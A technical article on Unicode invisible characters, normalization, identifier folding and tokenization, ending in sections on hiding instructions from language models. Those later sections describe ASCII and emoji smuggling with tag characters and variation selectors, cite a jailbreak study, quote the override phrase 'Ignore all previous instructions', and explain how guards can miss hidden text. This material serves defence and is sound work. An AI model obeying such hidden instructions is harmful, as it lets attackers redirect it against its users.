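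NFC and NFKC should not be redefined to remove these characters, because some strings with different meanings differ only in their invisible characters. In Persian, the six letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh spell *nāmhā-ye*, "the names of". With a zero width non-joiner (U+200C) after the heh, they spell *nāme-i*, "a letter" (the kind one posts). The non-joiner keeps the heh from connecting to the next letter, so a reader sees two different words. The Iranian national standard calls the character a "pseudo space", according to the Unicode Consortium, and for a Persian reader it separates parts of a word much as a space would.

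The Unicode Consortium makes this a requirement for software. A program that claims not to change a text's interpretation may replace characters only with canonically equivalent ones. Deleting a character that the program can't interpret counts as a change of interpretation. Websites and databases apply NFC to all kinds of text on the understanding that it changes nothing of substance. The World Wide Web Consortium's specifications recommend NFC for web content, which would be bad advice if NFC merged Persian words.

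U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER is an even clearer case, because one of its main uses depends on normalization leaving it in place. The biblical spelling of Jerusalem ends with the letter lamed carrying two vowel points, patah and then hiriq, before the final mem. Patah has combining class 17 and hiriq has 14, so normalization swaps them. Their order matters because both sit in the same area under the letter, whereas swapping most marks with different classes makes no difference. A scholar who needs the original order can put U+034F between them. Its class is 0, so neither point can move past it.

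If normalization deleted U+034F before reordering, the vowel points that the character keeps in order would change places. If it deleted U+034F after reordering, patah would be left directly before hiriq, and normalizing again would swap them. That would violate the Unicode Consortium's design goal that normalizing a second time should change nothing.

The Consortium's annex on normalization even specifies a process that can add this invisible character to text that had none. A text could contain the digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts and one dot below. Normalization puts the dot before all the umlauts, so a program must hold more than 10,000 characters in memory before it can output the first mark. The Stream-Safe Text Format avoids this by inserting U+034F into any run of more than 30 marks with non-zero classes. Ordinary text never has such runs, so a filter will rarely encounter a U+034F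 inserted this way.

Variation selectors can preserve differences in character shape that normalization would otherwise remove. Unicode includes 1,002 compatibility ideographs from older East Asian character sets, mostly duplicates or slight variants of Chinese characters it already had. Each has a canonical mapping to the main character, so even NFC replaces it. For example, NFC turns U+FA19, an older form of the Japanese character for "god", into U+795E, which Japanese fonts normally draw in the modern form. That can matter to someone whose family name uses the older form.

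To get around this, the Consortium defined one variation sequence for each of the 1,002 characters. U+795E followed by the variation selector U+FE00 specifies the older shape, and NFC keeps both code points. If normalization deleted variation selectors, plain text would lose the older shape again.

The Consortium also restricts which characters can start a variation sequence, so that normalization can't break the sequence. The first character must have combining class 0, must not decompose, and must not combine with a character before it. The Consortium stated these limits less fully before version 16.0. The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced clearer wording on variation sequences and conformance for version 18.0.

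Other invisible characters affect layout more than meaning. Some bidi controls work in pairs, one to start a change of direction and one to end it, and the Consortium requires programs that edit text to maintain them correctly. U+FEFF is best known as a marker at the start of files, but in the middle of a text it forbids a line break, so according to the Consortium it "cannot be freely deleted".

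### Why a later version can't add deletion

The Unicode Technical Committee's own stability policy prevents it from changing NFKC to delete zero width spaces. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that normalizing a string gives the same result in every version from 4.1 on, as long as all the characters in it are assigned in the versions concerned. The string "pay", U+200B, "ment" is in NFKC today, so it must stay in NFKC. The Consortium's *Unicode Technical Stability Policies* makes the committee responsible for keeping its standards within such limits.

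The Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard*, an older text from around version 5.0, bars the committee from giving a decomposition mapping to a character that didn't have one or changing the number of characters in an existing mapping. The committee may correct a mapping only if there is a clear error, such as a typographic mistake, and the correction must still observe both limits. It can't change a character's combining class at all.

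The Hebrew points' combining classes were designed before the Consortium standardized the normalization forms, and they don't match how the points behave on the page. Because of that last rule, the Consortium can't correct the classes, so it recommends using an invisible character, U+034F, to keep the points in order.

This strictness protects stored data. A database may normalize every customer name on entry and use the result as a key. If the next version of Unicode normalized some names differently, searches for those customers would fail, and two distinct records might end up with the same key. A digital signature over normalized text would stop matching for the same reason. The Consortium illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Q-with-caron character. Even if a future version added it as a single character, NFC would still produce the separate Q and caron, because existing text already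 contains that pair.

The Consortium made a few corrections before version 4.1. To reproduce the results of an older version exactly, a program has to treat at most seven rare characters specially and fix the order in some sequences that no real text contains. Dropping hundreds of characters, some of them in daily use in Persian and Hindi, would be a much larger change.

The guarantee does not cover unassigned code points, because a program can't have data on characters that don't exist yet. Version 18.0 added 13,007 characters, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026). A program with older tables treats each of them as a starter without a mapping, which may be wrong. In theory, the Consortium could give a mapping to a new character in one of the reserved DI ranges, but only when it first assigns the character. The mapping would have to contain at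 least one character, so it could replace the new character but not delete it.

For protocols that can't accept this uncertainty, the Consortium defines a stricter process for stabilized strings. It works like ordinary normalization, except that the program must stop with an error if it meets an unassigned code point. It therefore rejects any string that contains one of the 3,769 unassigned DI code points, but it still accepts all 405 assigned ones, including the tag characters and variation selectors that attackers are more likely to use to hide text.

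### Why a library can't override the mappings

The Unicode Consortium does not allow a library to add a rule that deletes invisible characters and still call the result NFKC. It lets programs adapt some algorithms to local needs, such as sorting, where Swedish puts ö after z and German sorts it with oe. But it calls normalization "not tailorable", because programs that exchange text have to agree on which strings are equal.

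The rule extends to private-use characters, where the Unicode Consortium otherwise leaves nearly everything to the users. Two companies can agree that U+E000 is a capital letter or a space, but they can't give it a decomposition mapping or a different combining class. They may define a separate operation that works like NFC and also turns U+E000 into the letter a, for which the Consortium suggests the name "MyCompanyComposition". Developers can likewise write a sanitizer that applies NFKC and deletes unwanted characters, as long as they don't present the result as NFKC.

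A library that broke the rule would fail the official conformance test, a file the Consortium publishes of test strings and their expected results in all four forms. One part of the file lists individual characters, and any assigned character not listed there must come out of all four forms unchanged. This covers every assigned default-ignorable character except the two fillers. A zero width space in the input will therefore remain after NFKC in any conforming library, whatever the programming language or platform.

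### The case for a compatibility form that drops them

NFKC keeps these invisible characters even though it discards other information. It turns 2⁵ into 25, which is a worse loss than a missing zero width space in most English text. Its treatment of line breaks is especially hard to defend. NFKC replaces a no-break space with an ordinary space, which removes the instruction not to break the line, but it keeps U+2060 WORD JOINER, which has the same instruction without the space.

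A compatibility mapping replaces a character with a plainer equivalent, as when a no-break space becomes an ordinary space. The plainer equivalent of a word joiner would be nothing, and the definition of a compatibility mapping doesn't allow an empty one. The definition explains why the word joiner stays but doesn't justify it, since the Unicode Consortium wrote the definition and could have written another. The Consortium also concedes that some characters that might have received a compatibility mapping did not get one "for historical reasons", and the stability policy now prevents adding it.

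A better reply is that DI would have been a poor basis for a permanent rule. The guarantee for normalized text goes back to version 3.1, but DI has changed since then, and the Consortium does not promise to keep it stable. If NFKC had deleted DI characters, it would have removed the escape character under version 5.0, when the property still included control codes, and kept it under 5.1. The guarantee forbids this difference. The Consortium could have fixed a separate list for normalization, but it would have had to decide early and permanently which invisible characters matter in every script.

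The Persian example also applies to NFKC. Treating 2⁵ as 25, and perhaps even one Persian word as the other, may help someone searching an archive, but neither is acceptable to someone storing the text. The objection is therefore strongest for characters such as the word joiner and the soft hyphen, which only affect where lines break, and weakest for the joiners and variation selectors.

Automatic deletion would also create a security risk. The Consortium warns that removing noncharacters, the code points reserved for internal use, from outside text can cause security problems, and the same reasoning applies to invisible characters. A program might scan a message for a forbidden word, miss it because a zero width space splits it, and then normalize the message for storage. If normalization deleted the space, the forbidden word would reappear after the check. NFKC already creates this problem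 by converting fullwidth letters to ordinary ones, and deleting invisible characters would add to it.

For tasks that require deleting default-ignorable characters, such as comparing account names, the Unicode Consortium provides a separate operation, NFKC_Casefold, and leaves the four normalization forms unchanged.

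## Standard Unicode operations that do delete them

### NFKC_Casefold step by step

NFKC_Casefold is a table that gives each code point a replacement string, which can be empty. It has been part of the Unicode Character Database since version 5.2, in the file DerivedNormalizationProps.txt. The Unicode Consortium defines the operation that applies it to a whole string, toNFKC_Casefold, in two steps:

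1. Replace each character with its NFKC_Casefold value.
2. Normalize the result to NFC.

The lookup in step 1 turns capitals into lowercase letters and compatibility characters into plainer ones, as NFKC does. It also replaces every default-ignorable (DI) code point with the empty string. The 11-code-point string that NFKC failed to clean comes out like this:

| Code points | Count before | NFKC_Casefold value | Count after |
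|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, y | 3 | unchanged | 3 |
| U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE | 1 | empty | 0 |
| m, e, n, t | 4 | unchanged | 4 |
| U+00A0 NO-BREAK SPACE | 1 | U+0020 SPACE | 1 |
| U+2460 CIRCLED DIGIT ONE | 1 | U+0031 DIGIT ONE | 1 |
| U+FE0F VARIATION SELECTOR-16 | 1 | empty | 0 |
| Total | 11 | | 9 |

The result is "payment 1", which NFC leaves unchanged. It takes nine bytes in UTF-8, compared with 15 after NFKC. The example doesn't show the effect of case folding because its letters were already lowercase, but "Payment ①" and "PAYMENT ①" would give the same nine code points. Case folding also turns ß into ss, so the German words *Maße* ("dimensions") and *Masse* ("mass") both become "masse".

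Calling an ordinary case-folding function and then NFKC does not give the same result as NFKC_Casefold. For example, U+3392 SQUARE MHZ is a single character that looks like "MHz". Case folding leaves it unchanged, and NFKC then expands it to the letters "MHz", whose capitals still need folding. The NFKC_Casefold table has these repeated steps built in and maps the character directly to "mhz". More importantly for a filter, neither ordinary function deletes default-ignorable code points.

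NFKC_Casefold deletes these characters before applying NFC, so NFC can also compose sequences that an invisible character had blocked. In the "café" with a joiner between the e and its accent, NFKC_Casefold removes the joiner, and NFC then merges the e and the accent into é.

For comparing two strings X and Y, the Consortium defines an "identifier caseless match", which adds NFD at the start:

toNFKC_Casefold(NFD(X)) = toNFKC_Casefold(NFD(Y))

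The extra NFD handles rare cases involving one Greek mark, U+0345. The Consortium also defines a "compatibility caseless match", which ignores case and compatibility differences but deletes nothing.

### Why names can lose characters that text must keep

The Consortium's reason for deleting default ignorables here is that they "should not make a difference when comparing identifiers". An identifier is a string that refers to a particular thing, such as a variable, a user account or a domain name. Two identifiers that look the same but refer to different things are dangerous, while treating two different strings as one identifier usually does little harm. For example, if someone registers one of the two Persian words that differ only by a non-joiner as an account name, nobody else can register the other.

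*Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (UAX #31; Davis and Leroy, 2025) distinguishes the form of an identifier that users see from the form that software compares. For example, a forum can display "Zoë" as its owner typed it and use "zoë" to check whether the name is taken. Where the two forms differ, the annex recommends ignoring default ignorables in the comparison. The comparison form can lose a lot of detail without harm because nobody has to read it, whereas software often stores NFKC output as the text itself, without keeping the original.

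Davis and Leroy also limit where folding may happen. A program that reads source code must first locate the identifiers and fold only those, leaving string literals and comments unchanged. A file name in quotation marks, for instance, has to keep its capitals. Under the annex, a program therefore may not run NFKC_Casefold over a whole document, even one made up largely of identifiers.

### The advice on identifiers, and the exceptions for joiners

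Davis and Leroy call default ignorables in identifiers "problematic" because their effects are mostly stylistic and the characters are often invisible. Someone can misuse them to create names that look identical but contain different characters.

The annex's default syntax nevertheless accepts variation selectors and the two zero-width joiners. A language designer who doesn't want them has to opt out, which a participant on a C++ mailing list found surprising given the security implications. Leroy (2024), in *Re: UAX Profiles*, replied that modern languages such as Persian need the joiners for correct spelling. *Conformance with UAX #31*, an annex to a draft of the C++ standard, prohibits all format characters in identifiers.

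Davis and Leroy provide a profile that language designers can use to exclude every DI code point from names. It needs an exception if the language allows emoji in names, because emoji sequences use 98 DI code points: the zero width joiner, U+FE0F and 96 tag characters. The exception applies only inside a valid emoji sequence. For example, a name can contain a joiner between a cat and a black square, because the three together form the black cat emoji, but not between the letters A and B.

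Hadley and Pournader (2026), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, start from the opposite default. Their security profile restricts all default ignorables, and since version 15.0 this has included the joiners. They concede that a blanket ban makes it impossible to write some common words correctly, so a system may let the joiners back in, but only in contexts where they normally change what the reader sees:

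- A non-joiner (U+200C) may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example.
- A non-joiner may follow a virama, a sign in Indic scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, if another letter comes next. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs one.
- A joiner (U+200D) may follow a virama if no dependent vowel sign comes directly after it. Without its joiner, the first word of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala has an unacceptable shape.

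Each rule also requires an earlier letter, the one that the virama or the connection belongs to. A joiner between two Latin letters satisfies none of the three rules. A run of joiners also fails, because at least one of them will have another joiner where the rule requires a letter or a mark. The rules are therefore useful well beyond identifiers, although a filter for ordinary text would also have to allow emoji sequences, which they leave out.

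### What domain names delete and what they reject

The same problem arose two decades ago, when domain names began to allow letters outside ASCII. Two people who type what they believe is the same name should reach the same site. *Preparation of Internationalized Strings ("stringprep")* (RFC 3454; Hoffman and Blanchet, 2002) sets out a general procedure for this. A program maps characters using a table, normalizes the result with NFKC if the protocol calls for it, and returns an error if any prohibited character remains. It can then check right-to-left text.

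The mapping step includes a list of 27 characters "commonly mapped to nothing". Five, including the soft hyphen and the zero width space, affect only line breaking. The other 22, including both joiners and the first 16 variation selectors, affect the choice or placement of glyphs and, in Hoffman and Blanchet's view, carry no meaning. The Persian example shows that the non-joiner does carry meaning, at least in text.

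Bidi controls and tag characters are not on the list. Hoffman and Blanchet put them in tables of prohibited characters, so a protocol that uses those tables rejects the whole string. The zero width space and the joiners are in prohibition tables too, but this doesn't affect a protocol that has already deleted them in the mapping step.

Nameprep was the version of stringprep for domain names, under the rules now called IDNA2003. An early draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) required programs to follow Nameprep's mapping table even if the table contained errors. That is sensible for comparison, where agreement between programs matters more than the correctness of any one entry. But the tables were tied to Unicode 3.2 and became outdated as Unicode added characters. IDNA2008, which replaced IDNA2003, works from character properties instead. It doesn't delete any characters itself,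 and it disallows default ignorables except for the two joiners, which it accepts in certain contexts.

People still type or paste domain names containing characters that IDNA2008 disallows. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* (2024), a draft of Unicode Technical Standard #46 (UTS #46), describes a step that software can run before looking up a name. The step is based on NFKC_Casefold, with several exceptions to its deletion of default-ignorable code points, and ends with NFC. Bidi controls and tag characters cause an error, as they did under IDNA2003, and so do unassigned code points. The joiners stay in the name, and software can optionally check their context.

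The three operations therefore delete noticeably different sets:

| Character | NFKC_Casefold | Nameprep | UTS #46 from version 16.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| U+200C ZERO WIDTH NON-JOINER | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| U+202E RIGHT-TO-LEFT OVERRIDE | deletes | error | error |
| U+E0061 TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER A | deletes | error | error |
| U+3164 HANGUL FILLER | deletes | changes to U+1160 | deletes |
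| U+E0100 VARIATION SELECTOR-17 | deletes | error when registering, keeps when looking up | deletes |
| U+E0200 (reserved) | deletes | error when registering, keeps when looking up | error |
| U+1806 MONGOLIAN TODO SOFT HYPHEN | keeps | deletes | keeps |

The Mongolian hyphen is the only one of stringprep's 27 "mapped to nothing" characters that is not default ignorable today. The other 26 are a small part of the 405 assigned default-ignorable characters, so a sanitizer that copies the list misses nearly all the variation selectors and every tag character. Stringprep handles the tag characters in its prohibition tables, which are separate from that list. Nameprep treats variation selectors 17 to 256 as unassigned because they did not exist in Unicode 3.2.

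UTS #46 has moved closer to the DI property. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #46, Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* (2024), version 16.0 stopped rejecting some characters that had been disallowed only because IDNA2003 treated them differently. Software now deletes the Hangul fillers and the invisible mathematical operators instead of reporting an error. A name that arrives already encoded in ASCII, with the prefix "xn--", is still invalid if decoding it reveals a character that the table would delete. Deletion should have happened before encoding, so such a character means that an earlier step went wrong.

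### Using them in front of a language model

NFKC_Casefold suits the short names used around a model, such as tool names, user names and database keys. Suppose an agent has a tool called "send_email" and a third-party plug-in registers another under the same name with a zero width space in the middle. The two names look identical to a person reviewing the list, but they are different strings. If the program compares folded names, it can detect the duplicate and refuse the second registration. A user name consisting of one Hangul filler folds to an empty string, so the check for a missing name should come after folding.

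Folding does not remove U+2800 BRAILLE PATTERN BLANK, which is not default ignorable, so a name made of it still looks blank. Davis and Leroy caution that excluding default ignorables does not prevent spoofing in general, since a Cyrillic а can replace a Latin a without any invisible character. Folding can also merge names that look different. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are each encoded as a black flag followed by tag characters, and all three fold to the plain black flag.

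NFKC_Casefold keys stored under one version of Unicode may not match keys computed under a later one, because the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property can change. The Unicode Consortium guarantees a stable NFKC_Casefold result only for strings made entirely of characters that its default identifier syntax allows, which excludes bidi controls and tag characters. A system that keeps folded keys for years should either refuse names containing such excluded characters or recompute the keys when it updates its Unicode tables.

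NFKC_Casefold is a poor choice for filtering the prompt itself. It removes every DI character but damages the visible text even more than NFKC does. "US" becomes "us", access tokens and other case-sensitive strings stop working, and `Count` and `count`, which are different variables in most programming languages, become the same name. Like NFKC, it also turns 1½ cups in a recipe into 11⁄2 cups. It removes legitimate invisible characters too, so the black cat emoji turns into a cat and a black square. A model asked to proofread, translate or review code would be working on a different text from the one the user supplied.

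A better use of NFKC_Casefold is to apply it to a copy of the text and search that copy for suspicious phrases, keeping the original unchanged. If the program folds the search phrases too, it can find them in capitals, in wide letters or with invisible characters inside them, without a separate rule for each disguise. Positions in the copy may not match those in the original, because deletions shorten the text and some mappings lengthen it. The longest compatibility mapping turns one character into 18, according to Whistler. To cut a match out of the original, the program needs a record of which original character produced each character in the copy.

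However, searching a folded copy misses an instruction written entirely in tag characters. Folding deletes the instruction from the copy, but the model still receives it in the original. A program that passes on the original must therefore also check the original directly for DI characters.

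## What survives tokenization, and what models do with it

If no filter removes a default-ignorable (DI) character, it reaches the model's tokenizer, which turns text into a sequence of numbers. A few older tokenizers discard some DI characters, but most current ones keep them, often splitting one character into several tokens. Hidden text written in these characters can therefore still affect a model, so tokenization doesn't replace a separate filter.

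### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of strings, each with its own number. *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used tokenizer library, describes the process in stages. A normalizer may first change the text, for example by making it lowercase. A pre-tokenizer then splits the text into chunks such as words, and the main algorithm divides each chunk into vocabulary entries, called tokens. The model receives only the tokens' numbers. In Hugging Face's example, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917.

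Developers train the vocabulary on a large sample of text, so common words get one token and rarer words get several. Some older tokenizers replace any character that never occurred in the sample with a single token for unknown characters. This would destroy a message hidden in such characters, because every letter in it would become the same token.

Most current tokenizers use byte fallback. Their vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any character by its UTF-8 bytes. For example, the tag character U+E0061 is F3 A0 81 A1 in UTF-8. Unless the vocabulary has a longer entry covering some of these bytes, the tokenizer produces four tokens, which together identify the character exactly.

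*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 existing tokenizers. Eleven have byte fallback, and a twelfth, ByT5, works entirely in bytes. Twelve of the 14 keep zero-width characters; the exceptions are the tokenizers of multilingual BERT and XGLM, both older models.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, counted the tokens for each of the 256 numbered variation selectors. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of selectors:

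| Tokenizer | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 236 |
| Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0 | 15 | 240 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0 | 14 | 240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 7 | 233 | 0 |

The Llama 2 counts follow almost directly from UTF-8, in which 16 of the selectors take three bytes and the other 240 take four. One selector, presumably U+FE0F because it is so common in emoji, has its own token, and the rest take one token per byte. The Llama 3.1 counts may be one too low, because in the paper's three examples the Llama 3.1 token numbers nearly match the last three of GPT-4's four, and none corresponds to the first byte.

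Gao and colleagues also found that variation selectors can get four open-weight models to answer harmful questions that they would otherwise mostly refuse.

Hidden text can take many more tokens than visible text. An instruction of 40 letters in tag characters takes up to 160 tokens, while the same instruction in ordinary English letters might take ten. An unusually high token count for a short message is therefore weak evidence of hidden text, because some languages also need more tokens than English. With ByT5, Altıntaş and colleagues measured 7.72 tokens per Persian word and 4.40 per English word.

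An invisible character can also share a token with a visible one. *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, a GitHub bug report about software running Google's Gemma model, describes two vocabulary entries that both look like "#", one of which also contains U+FEFF ZERO WIDTH NO-BREAK SPACE. The software treated the two as the same string and kept only one, so it crashed when it had to turn the other back into text.

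### Normalization inside the tokenizer

A tokenizer that deletes characters usually does so in its first stage, normalization. Most of the 14 tokenizers apply no Unicode normalization. The Qwen 3 and Aya tokenizers apply NFC, TokenMonster applies NFD, and XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC. None of these forms deletes default-ignorable characters.

Some inference engines, the programs that run a model and return its output, also ignore the normalization specified in a model's files. Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared five engines in *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*. Alibaba's Qwen models specify NFC, which vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM apply through Hugging Face's tokenizer library. The other two engines, llama.cpp and ollama, do not read that setting and have no NFC function of their own. In a test with a Qwen model, a prompt containing a Korean sentence stored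 as separate letters came to 38 tokens in the first three engines and 102 in the other two.

This difference doesn't affect most hidden text, which NFC would have kept anyway. But it would affect a character filter placed in the tokenizer's normalizer, which would work in some engines and silently do nothing in others.

Converting a model to another format can also remove its normalizer. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese language model, reports that the tokenizer lost its normalizer in conversion to the Hugging Face format. The model had seen only lowercase text in training, so it did badly on text with capitals, and its developers at first got a misleadingly low test score. They repaired the tokenizer by adding NFKC and lowercasing, and it then matched the original on five test strings. The original normalizer also changed some invisible characters that NFKC and lowercasing leave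 unchanged, so the repaired tokenizer probably still differs from the original on text that contains them.

### The tokenizers that do remove some

The original rule for Manacá-1B came from SentencePiece, Google's tokenization library. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists `nmt_nfkc` as the default, a variant of NFKC with "some additional normalization around spaces". Developers can also choose plain NFKC, no normalization, or their own table, which may delete characters. SentencePiece stores the chosen rule in the model file.

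The additional changes are small. *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, a file in Microsoft's .NET tokenizer library, reproduces Hugging Face's version of them and lists every character affected. It deletes a set of control codes and replaces several other characters with an ordinary space. Only six of the replaced characters are default ignorable (U+200B to U+200F and U+FEFF). The tag characters, variation selectors, and bidi overrides and isolates all pass through unchanged.

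These changes probably explain XGLM's entry in *TokSuite*. Altıntaş and colleagues list its tokenizer as applying NFKC and also as normalizing or removing zero-width characters. NFKC alone would have kept those characters, though a reader could easily credit it with removing them.

Replacing an ignorable character with a space, rather than deleting it, can split a word. If "payment" has a zero width space after "pay", it becomes "pay ment", and a search for "payment" still fails. A Persian word that needs a non-joiner also breaks in two. *MoTo* (2026) argues more broadly that XGLM's use of NFKC destroys spelling distinctions that matter in Arabic, Persian and Japanese.

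Google's BERT, released in 2018, removes "any control characters" by default when it cleans text, according to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*. The 65 control codes are not default ignorable, but Altıntaş and colleagues list multilingual BERT as also normalizing or removing zero-width characters, so the cleaning must cover at least some format characters.

BERT's normalizer can also strip accents. Hugging Face's general accent-stripping step, as the .NET file shows, applies NFD and then drops every nonspacing mark. This removes all the variation selectors, but it also damages Hindi and Arabic text. Today's chat models mostly no longer clean text this way, but developers may still use BERT-style classifiers to screen text, so it can matter in a filter.

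### Early evidence that models read hidden text

A model could receive invisible characters as tokens without understanding them. The first reports that models did understand them surprised security researchers. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes the engineer Joseph Thacker, who found it "mind-blowing" that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand text in tag characters.

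*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) says that security researchers have documented the same behaviour in several leading models since 2024. The paper is about a legitimate use, in which a teacher hides text in an assignment so that the text shows up when a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot.

Models handle some invisible characters better than others. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, says that models often interpret tag characters directly as instructions. An attacker using other invisible characters can ask the model to decode them or rely on its tools to do so.

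### Reverse CAPTCHA

Graves measured how much tools and hints affect whether models follow invisible instructions. The test used 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer. A response counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

The hidden instructions used either zero-width characters or tag characters. Graves tried each type in four conditions:

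- no hint
- a system prompt naming the invisible code points and saying that they contained an instruction
- a system prompt with complete decoding rules
- the same complete rules, with the hidden instruction reworded as an attack that began "Ignore all previous instructions"

With a version of each question that had no hidden text, this gave 270 cases. Graves ran five models through them at least three times, both with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 responses. These were the compliance rates across all versions with hidden text:

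| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Every model complied more often when it had tools. The responses that complied usually contained code for turning the invisible characters back into letters, a simple task for a program. To run that code, a model presumably had to copy the characters into it, which would have been impossible if its tokenizer had dropped them.

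The averages overstate the danger from an attacker who can only write a document, because three of the four conditions included a hint in the system prompt. Without hints or tools, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With tools but no hints, rates ranged from 0 to 11%. The highest rates, 98 to 100%, occurred only with both hints and tools. An attacker who also supplies a tool description or plug-in can provide the hints, so the high rates matter most for agents that load third-party components.

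Even 11% is too high for an assistant that processes thousands of emails. But the hidden instruction was harmless, and a model that will give a wrong trivia answer may still refuse to forward invoices to a stranger. The scoring may also understate how often models read the hidden text, because a response that gave both answers did not count as compliance.

### Differences between models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 were vulnerable to different types of hidden text. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. A filter that removes only tag characters would therefore have given GPT-5.2 almost no protection.

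Graves suggests that the providers' tokenizers or training data account for this, but tested neither explanation. OpenAI's service might also have removed the tag characters before the model received them, which would explain why GPT-5.2 failed to read them even with complete decoding rules.

Rewording the hidden instruction as an attack lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Sonnet 4. Graves takes the decreases as a sign that Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 have learned to resist such language.

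This comparison is uneven because all the attack versions came with complete decoding rules, while the figures for the harmless wording also include versions with partial hints or none. The real drop in Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 is therefore probably larger than the measured one, and better hints could account for the whole rise in Sonnet 4.

The five models Graves tested are all older than those now in common use, and none are open-weight. Newer models may be better trained against hidden instructions, but they are also better at writing code. In his post, Rehberger expects models to get better at handling invisible characters over time.

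### Chat products and the models behind them

The security company FireTail tested chat products in September 2025. According to Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. FireTail reported the problem to Google, which replied that it would take no action.

A few months later, FireTail tried hiding text behind an emoji, which usually relies on variation selectors. FireTail's *peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern llms* (2026) reports that this worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to tag characters in the earlier test, so a product's result for one family of invisible characters is weak evidence of how it handles another.

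A test like this can't show why an attack failed, because a product that removes hidden text gives the same answer as one whose model receives the text and ignores it. The second product may become vulnerable when the company changes the model or adds a tool.

FireTail's result for Claude also seems to conflict with Graves, who found that Claude models read tag characters very well. Graves gave the models hints and tools and sent text through Anthropic's API, while FireTail tested AI platforms, where the company may clean the text before the model receives it. Developers using the API should therefore not expect the protection that chat products seem to have.

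### The text checked and the text delivered

Graves argues that filtering in the tokenizer would be the most robust defence, because the model would never receive the hidden text. This makes sense for a company that controls the model and all the software around it, but it is a poor plan for anyone else, since engines can ignore a tokenizer's settings and conversions can lose them. An application that uses a hosted model usually can't change the tokenizer, so it has to handle invisible characters before sending the text.

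Many applications already check text at that point with a guard, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a second model trained to recognize attacks. To make the text easier to check, a developer may give the guard a copy with the DI characters removed. The guard then misses any instruction written in those characters, as a search of a folded copy would, but the main model still receives the instruction if the application sends it the original text.

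The guard and the model need to receive the same text because attackers can use invisible characters in two ways. They can write an instruction entirely in tag characters, or they can put zero width spaces between the letters of a visible forbidden phrase, which a model may still understand.

| Guard checks | Model receives | Instruction in tag characters | Phrase split by zero width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
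| original | original | guard may miss it; model receives it | guard may miss it; model receives it |
| cleaned copy | original | guard misses it; model receives it | guard can find it |
| original | cleaned copy | model does not receive it | guard may miss it; model receives the phrase intact |
| cleaned copy | cleaned copy | model does not receive it | guard can find it |

Only the last arrangement handles both attacks.

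The same mismatch can arise without any cleaning code. If the guard is a classifier with a BERT tokenizer, that tokenizer removes zero-width characters that the main model's tokenizer keeps, so the two models receive different input from the same string. Cleaning the string before either tokenizer runs avoids this particular difference.

Invisible characters can also enter text after the guard has checked it. For example, a web page may contain `&#8203;`, the HTML code for a zero width space, which is seven visible characters. If the application decodes the HTML after the check, the code becomes a zero width space that the guard hasn't checked. Schwarz recommends treating any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until the system classifies it again, because later stages tend to accept earlier output without checking it.

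FireTail points out that an analyst who reviews a log sees only a harmless emoji, though the model also received the hidden instruction. According to Cybersecurity News, FireTail's detection monitors the raw input before and during tokenization.

To check that the model receives the same text the guard approved, an application can hash the message at approval and again just before sending it to the model. A hash is a short value computed from a string's exact bytes, so if the two hashes differ, some step changed the text in between.

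## What Unicode decided in 2026 about misuse of invisible characters

Before version 18.0, the Unicode Standard had no clear rule against storing data in invisible characters. The Unicode Technical Committee took up the question in January 2026 because an industry group wanted to use variation selectors this way for a legitimate purpose. By July the committee had ruled that use out. It postponed a wider rule that would also cover tag characters and other default ignorables.

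### Provenance data in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes specifications for recording who or what produced a piece of content. An image file can store this record, called a manifest, alongside the picture, but a plain-text string consists only of characters and has no separate place for it. The coalition therefore recommended encoding the manifest in variation selectors, which can hold any file invisibly.

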